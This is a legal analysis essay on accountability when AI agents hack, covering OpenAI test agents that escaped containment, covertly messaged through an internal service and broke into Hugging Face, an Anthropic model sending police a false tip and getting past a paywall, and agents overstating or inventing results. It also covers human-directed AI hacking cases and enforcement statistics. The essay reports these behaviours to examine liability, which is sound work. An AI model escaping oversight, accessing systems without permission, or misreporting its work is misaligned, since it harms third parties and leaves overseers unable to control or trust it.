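OpenAI's agents tried to hack several websites while looking up data, and other companies have had similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies on 12 November, cites two involving Anthropic's models. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In the other, a model got past a paywall to reach vote counts in the state of Georgia. Johnson's article for the news site CyberScoop, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), also lists Meta and Google among the companies whose models have carried out hacks. The false tip shows that the problem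 is wider than hacking. Giving false information to the police is normally a crime only if the person knows it is false, and the model could have sent the tip without anyone at Anthropic knowing about it.

### The intent that American hacking law requires

The basic hacking offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have accessed the computer "intentionally". Congress changed the word from "knowingly" in 1986 so that prosecutors would pursue people who clearly meant to enter somebody else's system, and not those who entered one by mistake or through carelessness. Under Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the accused knew, when they acted, why they had no permission to enter.

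Two of the Act's offences require intentional access but not intent to cause the damage that follows the break-in. Recklessness about the damage is enough for one, and the other requires no fault about the damage. Sending a harmful program or command is a separate offence that requires intent to cause the damage.

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had not meant to harm the computers, but the program copied itself much faster than he expected and many of them crashed. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, even though he had not intended the damage. If the program had instead escaped from a sealed laboratory network, which is closer to OpenAI's situation, Morris would have lacked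 the intent to access anybody's computer, and the conviction could not have stood.

Lawyers disagree about how much it matters that nobody told the agent to break the law. PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a public debate about what should happen when the hackers are not human. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that anyone who replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would have something "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm is right about the conduct, but his substitution also adds a person who knew about the target and intended to enter it, and the prosecution lacks that mental element.

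Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not use the current Act to bring charges over these hacks. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A bill to amend the Act is before Congress. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way.

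Each incident strengthens Kajunju's argument, but it shows only that a company knew of a general danger. Suppose a company has lost control of its AI agents 80 times in a million test runs. An escape in any particular run is then very unlikely, but another escape somewhere in the next million runs is almost certain. A company that carries on regardless may be reckless, and a court might even say that it knows somebody will be hacked. That does not mean that anyone at the company intends to access any computer outside the test. Prosecutors would be asking the court to read the statute as though Congress had never replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally".

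German law requires only conditional intent for data espionage, but the staff who resumed the tests on 7 July may not have had even that. They had first taken the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used, which suggests they trusted that the problem was under control. If so, they were at most negligent, and negligent data espionage is not an offence.

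### Hard AI crime

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call such cases "hard AI crime" in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The term covers conduct by an AI system that would be criminal if a person had done it, but that a court cannot trace back to any person's guilt. Version A is an easy case because the break-in traces back to the user's order. A case can be hard because so many people contributed to the system that nobody can work out who did what, or because each person's fault was too slight to justify punishing them for the result.

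The Hugging Face breach fits the definition on the facts published so far, but for a more ordinary reason. OpenAI gave the agents their task, and its records show much of what the agents did and when staff responded. But carelessly letting a program break into a computer is not a federal crime, and this was true long before AI agents existed.

The federal Clean Water Act does punish negligence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a railway supervisor in Alaska was in charge of a construction site where a digger struck an unprotected oil pipeline, and oil ran into a river. He was at home at the time and had not meant any oil to spill, but an appeals court upheld his conviction and prison sentence for negligently discharging oil. If a comparable offence covered break-ins, prosecutors could ask whether named people at OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and the breach might no longer be a hard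 AI crime.

So the responsibility gap in this case comes partly from the choice of offence. A different gap would remain if everyone had taken reasonable care and the agents had escaped anyway. Nobody would then be guilty even of a negligence offence, and it is hard to see why anybody should be. Abbott and Sarch consider punishing the AI system itself in such cases, but prefer modest changes to the law that applies to humans.

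### A duty to deal with a danger one has created

*R v Miller* (1983) is the leading English case on the duty to deal with a danger one has accidentally created. A man squatting in a house fell asleep while smoking. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised what he had done, he had to take whatever reasonable steps he could, such as calling the fire brigade.

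The rule helps prosecutors because it lets them look for guilt after the accident. The user in version C is innocent when the AI agent logs in. If the user then watches it copy the rival's private prices and lets it finish, the user has created a danger, knows about it and could end it with one click. An English prosecutor could argue that the user committed the offence from that moment. The argument is harder in the United States, since the word "accesses" describes something a person does, and courts have mostly applied duties of this kind to deaths and injuries.

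Probably nobody at OpenAI was in Miller's position. By the company's account, the break-in ended on 13 July and staff first connected it with their agents on 20 July, so nobody was watching while it happened. Prosecutors would have to rely on the earlier warnings. Staff responded to the most serious one by taking the package service offline, which they would argue was equivalent to calling the fire brigade. The prosecution would reply that two days was a short time in which to decide that the danger had passed.

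Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a similar duty to company managers in 1990. Customers had reported breathing difficulties and other illness after using the company's leather spray. The managers decided at a special meeting not to recall the spray, and more customers fell ill. The court upheld convictions for those later injuries. It also held that a manager could not escape liability by saying that the others would have outvoted him, because each had to do what he could to bring about a recall.

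That reasoning fits a company whose managers learn that its AI agents keep escaping and decide together to carry on. It would stop them from using the collective decision as a defence. But at least some of the leather-spray convictions required only negligence, because German law punishes negligent injury. For data espionage, the prosecution would have to show that the managers had accepted the prospect of further break-ins. The duty to act makes up for the missing conduct, but the prosecution must still prove the mental state.

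### Company officers and the company itself

American courts sometimes convict senior managers without proof that they knew about an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a national supermarket chain's warehouse, and the company did not fix the problem in time. John Park, the company's president, said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the food and drug statute. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

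Park paid a small fine, but the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine can lead to prison. Two egg-company executives each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld the sentences two to one. One judge in the majority thought imprisonment required at least negligence, and found that the executives had been negligent in running the farms.

The *Park* doctrine fits a well-informed head of an AI laboratory fairly well, because that person can order a halt to testing, pay for better monitoring and ask what happened to the last alert. But courts have developed it mainly under public health laws that require no proof of a guilty mind. A court that used *Park* to convict an executive of hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have to ignore the word "intentionally" in that statute.

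Under federal law, a company is also guilty of the crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If, as in Ohm's substitution, 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, OpenAI could hardly have avoided conviction, though it might have argued that they were cheating it, since a test with stolen answers measures nothing. But an AI agent is not an employee and has no guilt that the law could pass on to the company.

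Prosecutors could instead try to prove the company's guilt by combining what its human staff knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a court allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of different employees. This could matter here because OpenAI's security staff worked out on 27 June that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message system in early July. Combining these people's knowledge would show that the company knew more than any one of them, but not that it intended to enter Hugging Face, because none of them had any part of that intention.

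In Britain, a large company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud if somebody working for it commits that crime and the company lacked reasonable procedures to stop it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a senior person was at fault. But the offences still require a crime by an employee or another associated person, so an AI agent that commits fraud entirely by itself would not trigger them.

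Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to blaming the company as a whole. It lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. But an employee, agent or officer must normally have carried out the forbidden conduct. "Agent" here ordinarily means a person with authority to act for the company, and applying it to software because the industry uses the same word would be a considerable stretch.

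### Command responsibility

Military law has the best-known rule on failing to control others. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander with effective control over troops is responsible for their crimes if the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, and the crimes must have resulted from a failure to exercise proper control. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

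The rule applies only to the crimes the International Criminal Court can try, such as genocide and war crimes, so it has no bearing on Hugging Face. It has more appeal for autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human-rights expert, observed in a 2013 report that the traditional rule assumes an individual who is going to commit a crime, although a robot might seem analogous to a human subordinate. When a weapon kills civilians because of an error, there is no criminal plan for the commander to discover.

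Suppose a court ignored that difficulty and treated the weapon as a subordinate. A commander who should have known that it would hit civilians could then be guilty of a war crime through negligence. If the court treated the same weapon as a tool, the prosecution would normally have to prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. The commander's guilt would depend on how the court classified the weapon, and the lower standard would apply to a weapon that made its own decisions. Negligence is an acceptable standard for commanders of human troops partly because a soldier has committed a war crime and the commander has failed in a duty to restrain that soldier. With a weapon, the commander's carelessness would be the only human fault.

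The measures that Article 28 requires also suit people better than machines. A commander can try to prevent crimes by testing a weapon, restricting where it operates or withdrawing it. But the Statute also requires commanders to punish offenders or refer them to the authorities for prosecution, and a weapon cannot be prosecuted or punished. The closest equivalent is to retrain or scrap it, which prevents further errors but does not address responsibility for the harm already done.

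The International Criminal Court has been cautious about holding even commanders of human troops responsible. It convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for murders, rapes and pillaging by his militia in the Central African Republic. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, chiefly because the trial judges had not properly assessed what he could have done about the crimes from another country. A judge would face similar questions about an officer whose weapons act far away and within seconds.

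Command responsibility still applies if there is a guilty human between the commander and the AI system. Suppose an officer keeps using a targeting system knowing that it will hit a school, and a general hears about it and does nothing. The officer has committed a crime, and the general can be responsible for failing to stop the officer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The official inquiries made public so far have mostly relied on consumer-protection and other civil powers. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general served a similar subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly asked the company for more transparency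 (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California went further on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

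Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and does not require proof that a company intended to deceive. The state says that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community or a large number of people share. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it.

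According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A loss of control need not involve anyone else's computer, so the incidents were not necessarily all hacks. They are still important evidence of what OpenAI could foresee, depending on how many happened before July. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

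The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading communications as violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this statute and a related one. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost it far more than the claim about the incidents.

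The nuisance claim is more novel. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Lead paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already removed the danger by shutting down the research prototype and tightening its test environment after the breach. The state can answer that the nuisance is the way OpenAI tests its models, and that later models will be more capable.

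OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's Office. The company also said it had notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

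The reply about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that it followed normal practice. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many leading companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through prompts. But common practice can still be careless, and if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that the escape was unforeseeable. California's AB 316 also prevents OpenAI from defending itself simply by saying that the agents acted autonomously.

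The suit is at an early stage, and no ruling on the allegations had been reported by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated in a 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". Even a complete victory for the state would not show that anyone had committed a crime, because California needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities and can win without showing that any particular employee intended a break-in.

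### The facts that would matter most in a criminal case

A prosecutor would first ask what individual people knew between 26 May and 13 July, and above all whether anyone realised that AI agents were entering outside systems without permission. Knowing that the agents had taken over OpenAI's own package service is much weaker evidence, because the company was then the only victim. Obvious witnesses would include the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May, the staff who advised against stopping the run on 27 June, and whoever approved the restart on 7 July. A message from one of them saying "they will probably get out again, but we need the results" would help the prosecution more than all 80 incidents.

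When OpenAI discovered the breach is in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, an alert on its own systems revealed the breach on 19 July, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. The difference hardly matters for a hacking charge, because in both accounts OpenAI discovered the breach after the break-in had ended. But if internal records showed that somebody recognised the attack on 12 July and let it run, that person would be in much the same position as Miller, who woke to find his mattress smouldering and did nothing to put it out.

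OpenAI told its agents to attack, so a court would also want to know how clearly the instructions limited them to practice targets, and whether anyone had rewarded earlier agents for getting answers from outside the test. A developer that repeatedly rewards escapes and then orders another test starts to resemble the user in version B, who does not care how the agent gets the prices. OpenAI's report suggests its case is different, since it describes the agents' conduct as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

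Conduct after 21 July could be easier to prosecute than the breach itself. Nobody at OpenAI can now claim never to have heard of an AI agent escaping from a test. If a manager restored the old arrangements and another break-in followed, recklessness would be fairly easy to prove, though the federal hacking offence would still require intentional access. Staff could also commit a crime themselves by deliberately destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, which prosecutors could prove without having to decide what an AI agent is.

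## How often are people who misuse AI agents found and punished?

Guilt is much easier to establish when a user deliberately sends an AI agent against a victim, as in version A of the price-list example, than when nobody seems to have wanted the harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a court can convict the user only if the police find them. Nobody can calculate how often they do, because court statistics generally count offences such as hacking and extortion without recording whether the offender used an AI agent. Published cases suggest it is uncommon. Two of the best-documented attacks, both from 2025, ended with closed accounts and no named suspect. The clearest exception is in South Korea, where police announced seven arrests in October 2026.

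### Four documented cases

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the user supplied some preferred methods but left Claude Code to make tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the threats. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

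That September, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, the coding agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

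A year later, one person could do this on a larger scale. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and breached those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who watched the attacks, estimated that they cost about $5,000 in AI usage, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took. The manufacturer Deere, one of the victims, said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

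The fourth case led to arrests. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that seven people in South Korea allegedly stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations and used AI tools against 60 of them.

| Case | Targets | Work done by AI | People identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Tactical and strategic decisions; no percentage published | Nobody named; Anthropic mentions no arrest or charge |
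| Espionage, reported November 2025 | About 30 organisations, a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work | A state-sponsored group; Anthropic mentions no arrest or charge |
| Website break-ins, reported October 2026 | More than 1,200 sites, more than 100 companies breached | Almost all | A Chinese speaker, not named |
| Seoul data thefts, reported October 2026 | More than 90 organisations, 60 of them with AI tools | No percentage published | Seven suspects arrested; alleged ringleader sent to prosecutors |

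The shares of work are rough estimates by companies and researchers. They measure effort rather than guilt, because a person who writes 100 characters and does nothing more has still ordered the break-ins.

Other cases have been reported. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an amateur who breached 14 companies. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate attackers had by then used Cairn, the October hacker's choice of free AI platform. In November, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn had gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets.

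### Noticing the attack

A case begins only if somebody notices the misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes how its investigators work, lists automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as ways this happens. People who misuse agents try to avoid attracting attention. The espionage group started its campaign by pretending to do legitimate security work, but its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

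A developer can see only how people use its own models. The October hacker appeared to combine Claude Code with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so neither company would necessarily have seen the whole attack. If a user runs a downloaded model on private hardware, no developer receives the prompts. Cairn is open-source software that people can run themselves, so its author has no customer account to close. The author wrote that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks".

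Fagerland found the October hacker in a different way. Some Cairn users had accidentally left their installations open to the internet, and he found about two dozen that they were using maliciously, where he could watch the AI agents at work. He would not have found a hacker who had secured their installation, so the known cases probably include too many careless offenders. The proportion of offenders who are identified may therefore be lower than the known cases suggest.

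### Closing the account

Developers normally close a user's account once they are confident that the user is attacking people. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. That number cannot be used to calculate a punishment rate, because one person may open several accounts and some violations of a company's rules are not crimes.

A ban ends the user's contract with the company but carries no fine or criminal record. The user can try to open another account under a different name or move to a competitor. But a ban can interrupt an attack within minutes, whereas a prosecution takes months or years. Anthropic also used what it learned from both 2025 cases to improve its detection of similar attacks.

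However, closing an account warns the user, who may then wipe a computer or abandon a rented server in case the police come. Leaving the account open would give investigators more time to identify the user, but the user could keep harming victims in the meantime. In England, leaving it open could also make the company an accessory to the break-ins. Anthropic took a middle course with the espionage group, spending ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

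### Telling the police

The police may never hear about an attack that a company has stopped. Anthropic notified the authorities in the espionage case. In the extortion case, it shared technical indicators with them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). These are traces, such as network addresses and malicious files, that help others recognise and defend against the same attacker, but a name and a payment record would be more useful to a detective.

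Anthropic says it shares information with governments "when relevant", which leaves the company much discretion. English and American law do not generally require a business to report a customer's hacking. EU law requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but most data theft doesn't threaten either. American law also restricts when communications services may voluntarily hand over customers' messages, with exceptions such as emergencies. If those rules cover an AI company, it may have to wait for a warrant before disclosing the prompts that would best show what the user intended.

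Victims don't always report attacks either. In the South Korean case, only 15 organisations had reported harm by late October, according to the Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). That is about one in six of the organisations the group allegedly entered, and the police were still looking for more. Some victims may not know that anybody broke in, and others may fear bad publicity or claims from customers whose data they lost.

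### Finding the person behind the account

An account's records may lead to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of attacks in which criminals stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so the billing details for that period belonged to a victim. Resold access causes a similar problem, because the AI company knows the reseller but may not know the reseller's customer, who may have paid in cryptocurrency and given no name.

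IP addresses have the same weakness. In autumn 2026, hackers took data on at least 68,000 people from at least seven South Korean financial institutions, and officials suspect that they used AI agents. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that investigators had found 33 IP addresses by early October. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which may belong to a rented server or to an innocent person whose computer the attacker has taken over.

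Investigators may know a lot about an attacker without knowing who it is. Anthropic links one espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia, but knows one of the people involved only as a Russian speaker with an online nickname. CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's report mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for developing hacking tools. Such descriptions help a company decide whom to block, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant gave the instructions, and a language, a nickname and a familiar style of attack are not enough to prove that.

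Krook's scenario of an anonymous user shows that anonymity makes it harder to prove a user's state of mind, as well as to find someone to arrest. If nobody knows who wrote an ambiguous instruction, nobody can ask what that person knew or wanted. In version B, for example, investigators could tell from the coding agent's log that it broke in, but not whether the user had already looked for a lawful source of the prices.

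Investigators often depend on offenders' mistakes, and offenders who use AI agents still make them. The amateur Fadilpašić describes left serious flaws in his own work. A French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report exposed his server's address and several of his access credentials. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had attacked. If he did, the police may be able to trace the payments.

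### Securing the evidence

When someone commits a crime through a commercial AI service, the company may have an unusually complete record of it. The espionage group's coding agent documented each stage of the attack, including the systems it found and the data it extracted. People approved the move from exploration to attack and decided what to steal. If prosecutors had the logs of those approvals and proof of who gave them, they would have little difficulty showing intent.

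The AI agent's own account is less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. A log entry that reads "access obtained" may therefore describe a break-in that never happened. Prosecutors would have to check each such entry against the victim's records before charging anyone with that break-in, which would take a lot of work in a campaign against 1,200 websites. The person's instruction to the agent could still support a charge of attempt.

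The records also have to survive until the police ask for them. American officials can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days and can extend this by another 90, but the provider cannot preserve what it has already deleted. Foreign police usually need help from the American authorities to obtain the contents of an account. A review for President Obama in 2013 found that such requests took about ten months on average. Some countries, including Britain, have since agreed faster procedures with the United States, but a case can still depend on how long an AI company keeps its logs. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations that its systems had flagged as violations for up to two years, much longer than it kept ordinary conversations. The records of an attack that was not flagged at the time are therefore more likely to be gone when a victim discovers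 it.

When a suspect runs a model on their own hardware, any logs are stored there too. The police have to identify the suspect by other means and seize the computer before anyone wipes it. Victims' systems may show that somebody entered and what they took, but they won't contain the instructions the suspect gave the agent.

### Reaching a suspect abroad

A user in one country can direct AI agents against victims in a dozen others, as hackers could already do without AI. Countries usually have jurisdiction over attacks on computers in their territory, so the harder problem is usually bringing the suspect to court. Chinese law and the Russian constitution forbid extraditing the country's own citizens. A government can prosecute its citizens at home instead, but it is unlikely to prosecute hackers it sponsors. For the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, the realistic risk is an American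 indictment, which would expose its members to arrest if they travel abroad.

Reuters describes the October 2026 hacker only as Chinese-speaking, which does not establish the hacker's nationality or place of residence. Chinese speakers live in many countries that extradite.

Cross-border prosecutions can succeed if the suspect travels. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, took part in a large ransomware attack in July 2021, before AI agents could have helped him. Polish police arrested him when he crossed the border that October, Poland extradited him to the United States in March 2022, and a court in Texas sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison in May 2024. Even with a quick arrest, the sentence came almost three years after the attack. On a similar timetable, a sentence in the 2025 extortion case would come in mid-2028, so if no one had been sentenced by December 2026, that would not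 show that investigators had given up.

### The arrests in Seoul

The Seoul case shows what can happen when most of these obstacles are absent. The alleged ringleader is a 32-year-old man who, according to 何, studied arts and sport and taught himself to hack from videos and blogs. He also carried out mock attacks for a security company between 2019 and 2022. Police say he began with ordinary software that looks for weaknesses in websites. In late August 2026 he added a coding agent and Artex, a system that carries out security tests by itself.

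He then allegedly broke into 60 companies in 44 days. The group had entered about 30 in the previous year, so the rate rose roughly sixteenfold. Some of that increase may reflect practice or easier targets, but the police said an attack on this scale would once have required a whole hacking organisation.

The group also demanded a combined 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 victims, according to The Korea Times. Extortion gives investigators more leads than silent copying, because the offender has to contact the victims and arrange to receive money. The same police force could also reach both the victims and the suspects, so it did not have to wait for another country to extradite anyone.

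유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, reports the first arrest in South Korea for large-scale hacking with generative AI. The police sent the alleged ringleader to prosecutors in custody on 23 October and were still questioning the other six suspects. The expected charges, none of which is specific to AI, are intrusion under the country's network law, extortion and attempted extortion.

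In South Korea, intrusion carries up to five years in prison and extortion up to ten. When a court sentences someone for several offences together, the limit is normally one and a half times the highest maximum among them, which here would be 15 years whether there were six victims or 60. The court can consider the number of victims within that limit, but an offender who already expects a long sentence risks little extra by letting the AI agents continue.

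The case had only just reached prosecutors when these reports appeared, so no court had yet heard a defence. Arguing that the AI agents acted autonomously is unlikely to save the accused from conviction altogether, because he allegedly deployed them to break into companies. The argument could be more useful against individual charges. He might say that he never chose a particular hospital, or did not know that the agents had entered it. Prosecutors could reply that he wanted the agents to enter whatever they could. They could rebut this defence even more easily if he later demanded money from the victim.

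In an earlier case, a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi a suspended three-year sentence in October 2024 for creating malicious software with the help of AI chatbots. The chatbots only helped him write the program and did not attack anyone, so the court did not have to decide whether an offender can blame an AI agent's choices.

Other convictions may exist that nobody has recognised as AI cases. An indictment for hacking must describe the unauthorised access but need not name every program the accused used. If the accused pleads guilty, the AI agent's role may appear only in a police file or at a sentencing hearing that no journalist attends. Counts based on news reports therefore miss cases, probably including minor ones in which an AI agent did what an ordinary hacking program would have done.

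### How the losses add up

Cases can drop out at any stage, so punishment can be rare even if most cases get through each one. Suppose that 70 per cent of cases survive each of six stages: somebody notices the attack, reports it, identifies the user, secures the evidence, brings the user before a court and obtains a conviction. The share that ends in a conviction is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If only 20 per cent survive the identification stage, the share falls to 0.7<sup>5</sup> × 0.2, or about 3 per cent.

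These percentages are invented, and the steps are not independent, since a user who uses a stolen account may also be more careful about destroying evidence. But the calculation shows why closing more accounts will not by itself lead to many more convictions. It improves the first step, while the largest losses probably come later, when investigators try to identify the user or bring them to court.

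### The official warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the increase began in September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access. These are the situations in which the developer is least likely to know who the user is.

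The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but the Centre did not consider them new in kind and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

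The British advice is reasonable, since a secure server protects its owner whether or not the police ever find the attacker. But punishment is still needed, because AI agents can attack 1,200 websites for a few thousand dollars, and a user can profit even if nearly all of them are secure. The October hacker failed to break into more than nine out of ten of the websites targeted.

### Was ordinary cybercrime ever punished?

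Arrests and prosecutions for computer crime were rare long before AI agents existed. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. In Britain, the law firm RPC counted 47 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act in 2017, when the official crime survey estimated well over a million computer misuse offences in England and Wales.

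Those figures understate a persistent offender's chance of being punished, because they compare arrests or prosecutions with incidents, and one offender may be responsible for hundreds. If the police arrested the October hacker, that one arrest would account for more than 100 break-ins, but the arrest rate would be below 1 per cent. The British survey also counts every computer virus that affects a member of the public, including many that came from the same few people.

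German police figures are more encouraging. In 2023 the police recorded about 134,000 cybercrimes committed from within Germany and identified a suspect in about 32 per cent of them. That rate does not measure convictions, and it excludes unreported offences and attacks from abroad or from an unknown location, which are the hardest to solve. Still, it suggests that a hacker who attacks from the same country as the police runs a real risk of being identified, as the suspects in Seoul were.

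The reply is largely right that stolen identities, borders and victims who don't report the crime protected hackers before AI agents existed. But AI agents make the consequences worse, because they let more people commit these crimes and let each of them reach more victims. Suppose that a police force can fully investigate 50 hackers a year. If there are 1,000, each faces a 5 per cent chance of investigation. If AI agents raise the number to 4,000, the chance falls to 1.25 per cent, even though no case has become harder to solve. The force can limit the damage by pursuing the hackers with the most victims first, but it would have to leave many others uninvestigated.

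AI agents may also deprive the police of witnesses. Members of a hacking gang can quarrel, boast or testify against each other in return for a shorter sentence, but a lone user with 50 AI agents has no accomplices who could do so. The AI company's record of the user's instructions may make up for that, but only if the user chose a service that keeps one, and a user worried about the police can choose a downloaded model instead.

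## Which new laws have been proposed, and would they close the gaps?

Some people who misuse AI agents escape punishment because nobody finds them, and others would escape even if they were caught, because no offence covers what they did. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Most reformers want to change the offences, and a few want to make it easier to identify who is behind an AI agent.

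### The AI Agent Accountability Act

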